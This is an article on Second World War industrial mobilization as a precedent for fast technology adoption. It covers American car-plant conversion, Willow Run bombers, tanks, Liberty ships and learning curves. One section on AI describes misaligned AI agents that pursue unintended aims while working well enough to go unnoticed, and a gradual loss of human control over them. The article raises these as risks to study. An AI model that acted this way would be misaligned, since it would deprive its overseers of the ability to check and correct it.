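# Second World War mobilization as a precedent for rapid adoption of new technology, including AI

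## What wartime adoption means and how to measure its speed

Second World War mobilization was the rapid conversion of whole economies from civilian to military work between 1939 and 1945. Governments ordered factories to change what they made, drafted millions of people, rationed metals, and put devices that had only recently been experimental into daily use, including radar sets and the first electronic computers. Economists have mostly studied the episode to learn how the Allies won and how the war affected later growth. It is also one of the best-documented cases of governments forcing large organizations to adopt new technology faster, which is why it now comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI).

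The share of national income that each state spent on its military gives a sense of the scale of mobilization. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) compares this share across six powers. The percentages are at current prices, except the Soviet ones, which use constant 1937 prices.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
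| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

The Soviet share rose by 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942. Britain's largest two-year rise was 38 points, in 1939–41, and the American one was 31 or 32, in 1941–43. War did not guarantee a rapid shift. Italy's share never exceeded 23 percent, and Japan's did not jump until 1942–44, when the country was already losing the war and its economy was close to collapse. Harrison attributes both failures mainly to lost imports of fuel and materials. He also finds that tight central planning explains less than historians once believed, since the Soviet share peaked during an "administrative shambles".

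### Mobilization, conversion, adoption, dependence

A state mobilizes when it redirects labour, industry and government toward war, backed by legal compulsion. That compulsion distinguishes mobilization from a boom in arms orders. British and French contracts brought a great deal of work to American aircraft plants in 1939 and 1940, but no American firm had to accept them. By October 1941, a federal board was ordering manufacturers to stop using copper in almost all civilian products (Gropman, 1996, *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*).

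Conversion is a narrower term for turning existing civilian plants, tools and workers to war production. Makers of silk ribbon switched to parachutes, and typewriter companies to rifles. The United States did a great deal of this, and also built many new plants on bare sites, which is a separate process with its own delays. Tassava, in a survey of the American war economy, notes that executives in many industries resisted conversion because a firm that stopped making consumer goods could lose customers to a rival that kept making them. The car companies did not finish converting until 1942. Merchant shipbuilding expanded sooner, largely because the Maritime Commission, a federal agency, supported and funded new and larger yards. The whole industry had produced 71 ships between 1930 and 1936, while yards sponsored by the commission produced 106 from 1938 to 1940.

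Adoption is the regular use of a technology in real work, not its invention or first demonstration. Building one working radar set, or watching a test of it, is not adoption. Adoption also does not imply a gain in efficiency. Field (2025) argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that productivity in American manufacturing fell during the war.

Dependence is the stage at which an organization can no longer do the work at the needed scale without the technology. This can happen because the old method disappears, once the staff who knew it have moved on and the equipment has been scrapped, or because the volume of work outgrows the old method. War brings on the second kind of dependence quickly. The American armed forces grew from 330,000 in 1939 to more than 12 million at their peak in 1945. A way of keeping personnel records that was adequate for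 the smaller force may be useless for the larger one, even if every clerk still remembers it.

### Four dates

How fast a technology arrived depends on which two dates mark the start and end. Recording four dates for each case makes it possible to compare cases as different as a chain of radar stations and a system for rationing steel.

The date of the working prototype is the day a device or method first did its job in a test. For a method with no hardware, it is the day of the first full trial. First operational use comes when people other than the developers rely on the technology for their work, so that a failure has consequences for them. Use at scale begins when the technology has reached most of the units, plants or offices that need it. No natural threshold marks that point, so a date for it means little without a quantity, such as the number of sets or ships or the share of output.

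The start of dependence is the hardest of the four dates to establish, because nobody announces it. Historians usually have to infer it from dismantled equipment and reassigned staff, or from a breakdown that showed there was no fallback. Sometimes they can only narrow it to a range of a year or two.

The gaps between these dates have different causes, and war does not shorten them all equally. Between prototype and first use, engineers turn a fragile device into one that a tired crew can operate. After that, the speed of adoption depends on factories and training schools. A device that already worked in 1939 and reached a whole fleet by 1943 is evidence of fast production and training but not of fast invention. Accounts that begin in 1939 can easily make the invention seem fast too.

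Lead time, a related measure, is the time between the decision to have something and its use in quantity. That decision may come years after the prototype or, for some weapons, well before it.

### The war's calendar

Japan began fighting in China in 1937. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war on Germany two days later. In May and June 1940 German forces overran the Low Countries and France, and Britain and its empire fought on alone for about a year. Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 brought the United States into the war. The western Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944 (D-Day). Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in August.

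Harrison divides the war into two periods. Until the end of 1941 or some way into 1942, Germany and Japan used surprise and military skill to win large victories over economically stronger opponents. After that it became a war of attrition, in which the side with the larger output wore down the other. Germany, Italy and Japan began mobilizing before the general war broke out, and the Soviet Union also began in peacetime, but Britain and the United States waited until war looked inevitable.

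President Franklin Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission (NDAC) on 28 May 1940, founded the Office of Production Management (OPM) on 7 January 1941, and added the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board (SPAB) on 28 August 1941. The War Production Board replaced them in January 1942. In May 1943 Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization, which could settle disputes between the board and the armed services.

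The early bodies achieved some things, but Gropman judges that they failed because they lacked authority. NDAC had seven members, no chairman and no power to make decisions. When Roosevelt called on industry in 1940 to tool up for 50,000 aircraft a year, nobody told the commission which types to build. OPM never controlled civilian production. Donald Nelson, who ran the new board, SPAB, outranked OPM's head, William Knudsen, on priorities and allocations, although he was also Knudsen's subordinate.

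### When to start the clock

Field places the peak of American economic mobilization in November 1943. That was fifty months after the invasion of Poland, forty-two after the revival of NDAC, and twenty-three after Pearl Harbor. Counting from Pearl Harbor makes the mobilization look fastest, and there are some good numbers to support that view.

According to Field, barely 5 percent of real US defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. American plants built more than 300,000 aircraft in those years but had finished only 1 in 12 of them by Pearl Harbor, and those were generally not the largest or most expensive. The armed forces had reached 1.6 million, a small part of their later strength. The government rationed little or nothing apart from machine tools. Field therefore treats 1941 as a peacetime year for the economy, and the figures contradict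 the common belief that the country was close to full mobilization when Japan attacked.

Output figures are weaker evidence for a twenty-three-month mobilization from a standing start, because deliveries sometimes come long after orders. Gropman reports that in the second half of 1940 Congress appropriated $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy together had spent in fiscal year 1937. In July 1940, a plan to let firms write off new munitions plants over five years passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10. American policy was to build factories first, while Germany at that stage was getting more arms from the plants it already had. A country that spends its first eighteen months on contracts and construction will produce very little in that time and a great deal afterward.

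The lead time should include the decisions of 1940, but there is little reason to count the two decades of planning before them. A 1920 law required the War Department to plan for industrial mobilization, and officers wrote and revised four plans between 1922 and 1939. Gropman does not think the plans did what the officers hoped.

The end date also varies by product. By Harrison's figures, American factories built 38,500 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943 and 20,500 in 1944, while combat aircraft production rose from 54,100 to 74,100. A single figure for how long mobilization took averages over these differences. For any one technology, it is safer to count from the decision that started it.

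### A peacetime yardstick: the electric motor

Whether two or four years is fast depends on the comparison. The standard one is the electrification of American factories. The economist Paul David popularized this comparison in a 1990 paper on the dynamo, an electric generator, using it to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

A nineteenth-century factory typically had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), electricity was probably first used to drive factory machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling power. By 1889 electric motors supplied a little over 15,000 horsepower, about a quarter of one percent of the drive capacity in American manufacturing. Around 1900 steam still provided some 80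 percent. Electricity had overtaken it by 1920 and reached about 78 percent in 1929. It thus took more than thirty-five years to go from first use to half of capacity, and about forty-five to reach nearly four fifths.

Part of the delay arose because owners first put the motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then occupy one storey, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. That usually required a new building. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old plants that were still serviceable and unprofitable to replace. Cheap power from large central stations also came late, after 1914–17. Once the change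 came, total factor productivity in manufacturing, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades at less than 1 percent.

The yardstick partly reflects war, since electrification gained real momentum only during the First World War, which also cut off mass immigration from Europe and helped make labour expensive. Motors had to be adapted to every trade from printing to steel, whereas radar sets had a few military customers who wanted them for a few purposes, so some of the contrast between forty years and four comes from the kind of technology rather than from war. The share of horsepower is also only a rough guide to dependence, because some older plants were still turning their line shafts with electric motors in the 1960s. Allowing for these limitations, several decades is a reasonable estimate of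 how long a general-purpose technology took to remake industry when owners replaced their plants at their own convenience.

### Why the precedent comes up for AI

Between first operational use and dependence, an organization can test a system and still drop it easily. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. It might read an invoice, query the supplier, place the next order and update the accounts. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it may do its daily work well enough that nobody notices. If war shortens the time for testing, ministries and firms could come to depend on agents before anyone has checked what aims they pursue. This could go badly even if no system seizes power. Gradual loss of control is the erosion of human influence as AI systems take over more functions, until people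 can no longer do the work themselves or overrule the systems that do it. How fast AI would spread under wartime orders is disputed. The Second World War cases can inform a judgement about how quickly dependence sets in, but they are little help in judging how likely misalignment is, because motors and radar sets had no aims of their own.

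## The American car industry's conversion to arms

In 1940 American car companies made very little for the military, and by the summer of 1942 they made almost nothing else. The industry was one of the largest manufacturing industries in the world and employed about 516,000 people in 1940. It built 2.5 million passenger cars in 1938, compared with 1.5 million in the rest of the world. In *Arsenal in Transition*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence research institute, Wanek (2026) chose the industry as a test of conversion partly because no car maker was producing military equipment before 1939. The popular story that factories switched from cars to bombers within months is true of some products and badly wrong about others.

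### From 8 percent to 95 percent

Only 8 percent of the industry's workforce was on defence work in 1940. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the companies delivered $142 million of war products that year, equal to 4.7 percent of the value of their cars and trucks. In 1941 they delivered $933 million, or 25 percent. More than half of the 1941 total was motor vehicles and parts, which required little or no conversion.

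On 17 April 1941 William Knudsen, the head of OPM and a former president of General Motors, asked the car makers to build about 20 percent fewer passenger cars from 1 August. They largely agreed. The final terms of this first general cutback reduced production by 21.5 percent at Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, by 15 percent at medium-sized firms and not at all at small ones. The cut was less severe than it sounds because OPM measured it against the previous twelve months, when output had been at a record high. Before August, the companies stockpiled steel and built cars faster than ever.

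A rival agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, thought this far too little and announced a compulsory cut of 50 percent without consulting OPM. In August the government settled on 43 percent for the year to July 1942. The main purpose was still to save metal, and freeing factories for war work was secondary. Arms makers were running short of materials, and the car industry estimated that it had used 18 percent of the country's steel and half its rubber in 1939.

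After Pearl Harbor the government stopped negotiating with the car companies. The Office of Production Management froze all car sales on 1 January 1942, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. At its first meeting later that month, the new War Production Board ordered the companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas. Defence work in the industry grew by 46 percent in two months, and by July 1942 an estimated 95.1 percent of the industry was on defence production.

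That last figure is a share of the industry's work at the time, and by July the industry had stopped making cars, so the share would have been high even if arms output had barely grown. Machine tools are a better measure of how far the plants had converted. In June 1942, when the companies finished most of their conversion, they were using about 66 percent of their tools for war work.

### Why 1940 and 1941 went slowly

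The car makers had only recently come out of the Depression. Their sales rose from 2 million in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, and arms contracts looked risky by comparison because the new tools and factories would be of little use after the war. The companies could also refuse contracts, and Knudsen had no power to overrule them. In June 1940 he tried to persuade Ford to build the Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engine, but Henry Ford refused because some of the engines would go to Britain. Packard took the contract instead.

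By early 1941 officials had concluded that no company would convert its existing plants unless all its rivals did the same. A ban on making cars could guarantee that, unlike a voluntary scheme. Suppliers posed a similar problem. According to *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, many of the small firms best suited to making aircraft parts had valuable ties to the car companies, and aircraft makers had trouble signing them up until car output fell.

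Knudsen, for his part, moved slowly because he feared that closing the car lines before arms orders were large enough to employ their workers would cause heavy unemployment and break up skilled teams. The fear was reasonable, since five million Americans were still out of work at the end of 1941, by the figure Gropman cites. But this also suggests that the country had people to spare for an earlier start, and when car production did stop, unemployment never reached the level officials had expected.

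Early estimates of how much of the car industry's plant capacity could convert to arms ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's own at the low end. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the United Automobile Workers union, proposed building 500 fighter aircraft a day in the half of the industry's capacity that he considered idle, with no loss of car production. The companies said that only 10 or 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry said 50 percent could. Eighteen months later, 66 percent were making munitions, more than either side had estimated. Robert Patterson, the under-secretary of war, later told a Senate committee that the companies had supplied inaccurate figures. The committee noted that the companies changed their position only after the curtailment had made car production impossible. Wanek finds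 no direct evidence that they deliberately misled the government.

Reuther was wrong about other things. The air forces were short of bombers rather than fighters, and his plan relied on freezing designs that soon went out of date. The car plants' tools also proved easier to adapt than their buildings, which lacked the floor space and clearances for assembling large aircraft.

Arms plants could not start work without machine tools, the lathes and other powered machines that cut and shape metal, and these were in short supply. In 1940 most of them came from about 200 businesses with fewer than 100 employees on average, whose owners feared bankruptcy if they expanded and the orders then stopped. Delivery took six to twelve months, and contractors tended to order tools only after they had settled the main contract. Many of the tools did not yet exist, and Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just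 to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for its Dodge engine plant in Chicago and still had only three quarters of them in late 1943. Some firms hoarded idle tools while other plants waited. A robot factory today would also need machine tools before it could start work.

### New plants with public money

Converting car factories was only part of the car companies' move into arms production. In October 1941 they planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new plants that the government paid for, and the other 38 percent in converted car factories. A company could put its managers and engineers on arms work while its old lines kept making cars.

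Paying for the new plants had caused trouble from the beginning. In the summer of 1940, aircraft manufacturers refused to sign contracts while Congress debated profit limits and a five-year tax write-off for new plants. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for only 33. Congress passed more generous terms in October, but many companies and banks would not accept the remaining risk.

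The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body founded on 22 August 1940, took on the financial risk of building arms plants. It usually paid for the building and tools, kept ownership of both, and leased the plant to a private company to run. Such a factory is called a government-owned, contractor-operated plant. When the lease ended, the plant went back to the government unless the two sides had agreed otherwise. A car maker could therefore accept a very large arms order without spending its own capital on a building it might not want in peacetime.

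The corporation also built up a pool of machine tools so that contractors could draw on existing stock. Its first large purchase, in May 1941, was $235 million, and its orders peaked at $1.36 billion in 1942. These orders gave tool makers, who had been afraid to build ahead of demand, a buyer that would hold the tools until contractors needed them.

About half of the $1.53 billion that the corporation spent on plants for the War Department went to projects tied to car makers. The largest plant that the Army Air Forces sponsored was the Dodge engine works in Chicago. It cost $173 million and had as much floor area as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941.

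Some of this construction was probably avoidable. In January 1941 General Echols of the Air Corps complained that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were insisting on new facilities while smaller car makers such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige had idle ones. But the average lead times in the official history make the preference for new plants look less wasteful than he thought.

| Task | Months to full operation |
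|---|---|
| Build a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 (18 to the first acceptable aircraft) |
| Switch an aircraft plant to another type | 28 |
| Build a new aircraft-engine plant | 23 |
| Convert a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expand an aircraft plant already in production | about 21 |

Converting a car-engine factory took as long as building an engine plant on an empty site, because making the special machinery took about as long as putting up the building. Conversion was usually quicker for most other kinds of work. Both conversion and new construction took years. On the day of Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced an aircraft.

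### Willow Run

The most famous of the new factories was Ford's plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, which the government financed. It built the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. At first Ford was to supply only sets of parts, 100 a month, for Consolidated and Douglas to assemble elsewhere. During 1941 the government enlarged the plan to 150 sets and 200 finished bombers a month.

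Ford broke ground at Willow Run on 18 April 1941, according to Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days*. Knudsen had met the car makers about the first cutback the day before. Charles Sorensen, the Ford executive in charge, planned to build bombers the way the company built cars. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains that his team divided the B-24 into 11 major assemblies, then into 69 subassemblies, and worked out a building sequence from these. Each aircraft had about 1,225,000 parts, and the plant needed more than 30,000 dies, the shaped blocks that press metal into form.

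Until recently, skilled mechanics at other aircraft makers had put each aircraft together on the floor, adjusting the parts as they went. This method was slow, but design changes cost little. Ford's system, by contrast, required a great deal of work before the first aircraft and very little on each one afterwards, provided that the design stayed the same.

The first Willow Run bomber flew on 15 May 1942, according to Business Insider, but deliveries began only in September. That was about seventeen months after the ground-breaking, close to the average for a new assembly plant. Ford fell behind in the next stage, when it had to go from building a few bombers to building hundreds.

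In May 1942 newspapers as far away as New Zealand were telling readers that Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run might reach peak production before the end of the year (*Ford Bomber Plant*, Greymouth Evening Star, 1942). The following February Senator Harry Truman, whose Senate committee was investigating the war effort, announced an inquiry into Willow Run, which critics took to calling "Will it Run", and a Curtiss-Wright plant. He gave as his reason that there was "virtually no production at either plant" (*U.S. Plane Production*, Wanganui Chronicle, 1943).

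Members of Truman's committee blamed the plant's delays on a shortage of labour and design changes, but also found vast improvements over the year before. According to *Delay In Willow Run Production*, a newspaper report of their findings, Edsel Ford, the company's president, told them that more than 10,000 employees had left since the summer of 1942, about half of them for the armed forces. The plant then employed 30,000. Housing was so scarce that some workers had camped nearby until the state police evicted them in August 1942. Edsel Ford expected the plant to be building 20 bombers a day before the end of 1943. In September of that year the Army Air Forces' Materiel Command had so little faith in the schedule that it suggested that the government take over the plant's management. The War Department decided against this but put heavy pressure on the company.

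Willow Run's monthly output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, forty months after the ground-breaking. That is about 14 a day, still short of Edsel Ford's 20. *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (Correll, 2013) gives a rate of 500 a month, higher than the official count. Other sources cite a bomber an hour, and the museum's note on the *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* gives one every 63 minutes by March 1944. At that pace 428 bombers would take about 450 hours, so the claim is plausible for the hours when the line was running but not for round-the-clock production.

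In all, Ford delivered 6,791 complete B-24s and 1,893 sets of parts. It delivered four out of five of the complete aircraft in 1944 and 1945. By then the plant was extremely productive, partly because the labour needed per aircraft fell as total output grew, an effect known as the learning curve. In 1944 it produced a greater weight of airframes than any other American factory, and in its best month it reached half the peak monthly output of the whole German airframe industry. The official historians judged the experiment worth the money, although some aircraft manufacturers doubted that it was the quickest or cheapest way to get the same bombers.

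### Design changes and the block system

Ford needed a fixed design, but the Army could not provide one because crews in combat kept discovering that they needed more armour, guns or range. Correll counts 575 major design changes in Willow Run's first year. According to Wanek, a group of 372 modifications to the initial design took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. Changes to the nose turret gun in 1943 took another 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 hours of retooling.

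For a plant with 30,000 employees, 290,000 hours is less than ten hours each. Redesign was still disruptive because it fell to engineers and toolmakers, who were scarce throughout the aircraft industry, and the rest of the plant could not build the new version until they had finished.

Ford's solution was the block system, in which it built a set number of aircraft to one design, even when that design was already out of date, and saved the changes for the next batch. While the line built the old version, engineers prepared the layout for the new one. The Army got a steady supply of bombers, though they were not quite what it wanted.

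Modification centres fitted the missing equipment. The Army Air Forces opened one at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942 and eventually had 28, many run by commercial airlines because the manufacturers were too busy. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people. Two B-24s could leave the same line identical and then be equipped differently, one for anti-submarine patrols and the other for the desert. The Army Air Forces did not risk delaying production by moving more of this work back onto the assembly lines until the summer of 1944. Monthly output figures for earlier years therefore overstate how many combat-ready bombers were supplied and how quickly.

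Changes also made it impossible to know in advance what an aircraft would cost. The War Department often used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which it repaid a company's approved expenses and added a set fee. These contracts gave manufacturers the confidence to accept changes quickly, but less reason to economize. The department later renegotiated contracts to recover excess profits.

### Tanks

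Tank production developed in a similar way, but faster. The US Army built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, all with hand tools and each to a different design. After the German victories of 1940, it wanted thousands. Locomotive makers took some of the orders, but Knudsen thought they were too used to building a few specialized machines at a time, so he asked Chrysler to apply car-making methods.

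Chrysler made tanks in a new government-funded plant, the Detroit Tank Arsenal, rather than in a converted car factory. Construction began in September 1940 and finished the following April. Chrysler needed 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 specialized fixtures there to start making the M3 medium tank. Production had barely begun when the Army declared the M3 obsolete, and the M4 Sherman replaced it. K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, recalled after the war that the company "never once had all of the machine tools and equipment" listed in its schedules.

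American tank output rose from 331 in 1940 to about 4,050 in 1941 and 24,997 in 1942. It would have risen faster with better control of materials. In November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks was delaying more than 10,000 tanks. The Controlled Materials Plan tightened metal rationing a few months later. By 1943 the Army had too much tank-making capacity. Its sixteen tank plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000, and four of the plants closed before the end of the year.

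### What took months and what took years

Once the War Production Board had the authority to stop car production, it needed only one meeting and a few days' notice to do so, although the government had spent most of the previous year arguing about smaller cuts. Companies could also start making trucks and jeeps quickly, because these were similar enough to passenger cars to be made in existing factory space. The Army had helped in 1940 by dropping a rule that forced it to accept the lowest bidder, which let it buy from fewer manufacturers and limit the number of models.

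Car companies took years to reach peak production of aircraft engines and bombers. They eventually built more than half of all American aircraft engines, arguably their greatest contribution to the air war, but engine output peaked in August 1944, two and a half years after the last civilian cars. Much of that output came from plants that the government had authorized in 1940 and 1941. The Willow Run bomber plant needed forty months to reach its best output. Baime's popular account repeats a newspaper's description of it as "the production miracle of the war". The plant was a considerable industrial achievement, but it is poor evidence that a car industry can switch to bombers on demand.

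Compulsion still made a difference in 1942 because it freed steel and rubber and pushed suppliers toward war work. The companies formed a joint council and began sharing patents and manufacturing secrets. But an order to stop making cars could not supply missing lathes, and an earlier ban probably would not have brought forward heavy bomber production nearly as much as truck production.

Military equipment that resembles civilian goods is still quicker to replace than purely military equipment. In *Industrial Mobilization*, Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020) calculated that American industry, running at surge rates, would need an average of 8.4 years to replace the armed forces' existing stocks of major weapons. Wheeled vehicles and other equipment with civilian counterparts would take less time, while aircraft and especially ships would take longer.

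## How aircraft and ship output rose while labour per unit fell

American factories delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944. The Army Air Forces' tables, *Aircraft and Equipment*, count aircraft that the services accepted at the factory, including experimental models and some that Canadian plants built with American money.

| | Military aircraft | Multiple of previous year | Heavy and very heavy bombers | Trainers |
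|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | – | 61 | 2,731 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 319 | 9,376 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 2,618 | 17,632 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 9,616 | 19,942 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 16,334 | 7,578 |

Output rose nearly sixteenfold in four years, almost doubling each year on average. It more than tripled in 1941, from a very low base, but rose by less than 12 percent in 1944.

Estimates of aircraft output in 1939 differ. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes for the whole year. The Aerospace Industries Association's yearbook, *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945), counts 143 military aircraft in January 1939 alone, a rate of about 1,700 a year. The lower figure may leave out trainers or exports. Output grew by an average factor of 2.2 to 2.5 a year from 1939, depending on which figure is more accurate.

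These numbers understate the growth because the aircraft became much bigger. Trainers fell from 45 percent of deliveries in 1940 to 8 percent in 1944, while annual deliveries of heavy bombers rose from a few dozen to more than 16,000. The historian Irving Holley, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Aircraft production during WWII* (2020), found that the average American bomber weighed 7,709 pounds in 1940 and more than 20,000 in 1945. Early in 1941 the industry delivered about 4 million pounds of airframes and spare parts a month, or about 4,000 pounds per aircraft. The totals in *The Production Record* give an average of about 9,500 pounds over the whole programme. The total weight of aircraft produced, the industry's usual measure of output, grew 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, an average of 2.3-fold a year.

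Much of this growth came from hiring. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944), the industry had no more than 100,000 workers in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. But the weight of airframe accepted per employee also more than quadrupled, from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. The industry then shed 14 percent of its workforce by August 1944 and still met its schedules.

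### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel that yards could build quickly, is the other famous case. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, notes that eighteen American yards built 2,710 of them between 1941 and 1945, the most ever built of any ship model. Yards sped up production partly by welding the hull plates instead of riveting them.

The first Liberty ship, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel-laying to delivery in 1941. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying the keel, but this was a publicity exercise, and workers had assembled large parts of the ship in advance.

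The fall in building time overstates the saving in labour, since a yard can finish a ship sooner by assigning more workers to it or by doing more of the work before the keel is laid. But a Liberty ship did take 55 percent fewer labour hours in December 1944 than in December 1941, which means output per hour grew by about 30 percent a year.

### The learning curve

The learning curve, which reduced the labour per bomber at Willow Run, has a simple formula. Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published it in 1936, and it is also called the experience curve or Wright's law:

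cost of unit *n* = cost of unit 1 × *n*^*b*

Here *n* is the number of units the plant has built so far, and *b* is a negative number that sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *n* therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage. On an 80 percent curve, roughly what Wright found for aircraft, each doubling cuts the cost to 80 percent of its previous level, so *b* is log 0.8 / log 2, or about −0.32.

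| Unit | Labour, as a percentage of unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 48 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 5 |

The thousandth aircraft takes about 11 percent of the labour of the first. The first thousand together take about 159 times as much labour as the first one, an average of 16 percent each. More than half of the fall in labour per aircraft comes within the first ten. The next large fall takes another ninety aircraft, and the one after that takes another nine hundred.

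On this curve, labour per unit falls quickly in wartime because new products go through many doublings of cumulative output in a short time. But the predicted fall depends heavily on where the count begins. A plant that starts a new bomber at unit 1 and builds a thousand goes through ten doublings. The American aircraft industry as a whole had built around 60,000 aircraft before the war and built about 300,000 during it, which is only 2.6 doublings. On an 80 percent curve, labour per unit would fall by 89 percent over the plant's ten doublings and by 44 percent over the industry's 2.6.

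Wright ran American aircraft production during the war and reputedly used his rule to forecast costs. The government also used it to negotiate contracts. It was evidently good enough for planning, but a rule can predict costs well without explaining why they fall.

### How much of the saving came from experience

In peacetime, falling costs alongside rising output have several possible explanations. Customers buy more of a product as it gets cheaper, so sales rise as costs fall even if nobody in the factory learns anything. Output also tends to grow at a steady rate, so cumulative output rises steadily over time. This makes it hard to tell whether costs fell because the factory had built another thousand units or because another year had passed, with better machines and materials arriving from other industries.

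Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) argue in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that the war comes close to being a natural experiment on this question. Orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed and little on price. Output also surged, levelled off and fell, so it was not closely correlated with time. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car continued to fall.

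The three economists assembled three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly series on labour per unit, with 124 for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 from Ford's archive, mostly for motor vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, drawn partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third consists of price indices for contracts of the War Department and its branches. In each set they estimated how much costs fell with experience and how much with time alone.

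| Data | Saving per doubling of the running total, after allowing for time (percent) | Share of the fall in cost due to time (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 14 | 33 |
| Unit cost of products | 4 | 60 |
| Contract prices | 7 | 54 |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) found, as did its earlier version, that experience and time contributed about equally to the savings. Without a time trend, the labour data give a saving of 20 percent per doubling of cumulative output, which is Wright's original figure. The traditional estimate therefore credits experience with some savings that would have come anyway.

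Labour per unit fell by 6.6 percent a month, compared with 0.8 percent for unit costs and contract prices. Labour fell faster partly because aircraft, which improved unusually fast, dominate the labour data, and partly because factories were replacing labour with machinery, which they had to pay for. Applying the 80 percent curve from wartime airframes to the full cost of military goods would therefore overstate the savings.

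The results for contract prices are also fragile. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared. Prices in the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, rose during the war. The labour results were much more robust, but the time trend alone accounts for a fall in labour per unit of more than 20 percent a year, far more than general technical progress could plausibly explain. The trend probably includes effects of mobilization itself, such as new plants overcoming early problems. If so, it is not really independent of the surge in orders.

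Machinery is the main alternative to experience as an explanation for the fall in labour per ship. A worker with a crane and an automatic welder will finish more hull sections than an equally experienced worker without them. Early studies of the Liberty yards, including an influential one by the economist Leonard Rapping in 1965, had poor data on equipment and attributed the gains to learning. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used the records of Calship, one of the largest yards. He found that output per worker had risen along with capital per worker, while quality had fallen, as measured by a ship's chance of developing fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Together with new methods and fuller use of the yard, these changes accounted for virtually all of the gain in output per worker.

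Thompson's 2001 article, as Lafond and colleagues summarize it, also concludes that earlier work greatly overestimated the effect of learning and that the improvement came mostly from added capital. This means that someone had to pay for the equipment first, and that a yard with the same experience but no new cranes would have improved much more slowly.

Management also made a difference. A wartime study by Allan Searle found that labour per ship fell at rates that varied more between yards than between ship types within a yard. The economist Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when the plant reduced output, although its workers were still gaining experience. Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern across their larger set of products, as the Ford armoured car illustrates.

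### Plants that had run out of room

Mishina's result suggests that some of the productivity gains economists attribute to practice may come from pressure to produce more. Ilzetzki (2024) tested this in *Learning by Necessity*, using monthly records from American aircraft plants. The test had to account for the government giving more orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly. Because of this, a simple comparison would show productivity rising with orders even if the orders had no effect. In the traditional regressions, productivity was already improving before the extra demand arrived.

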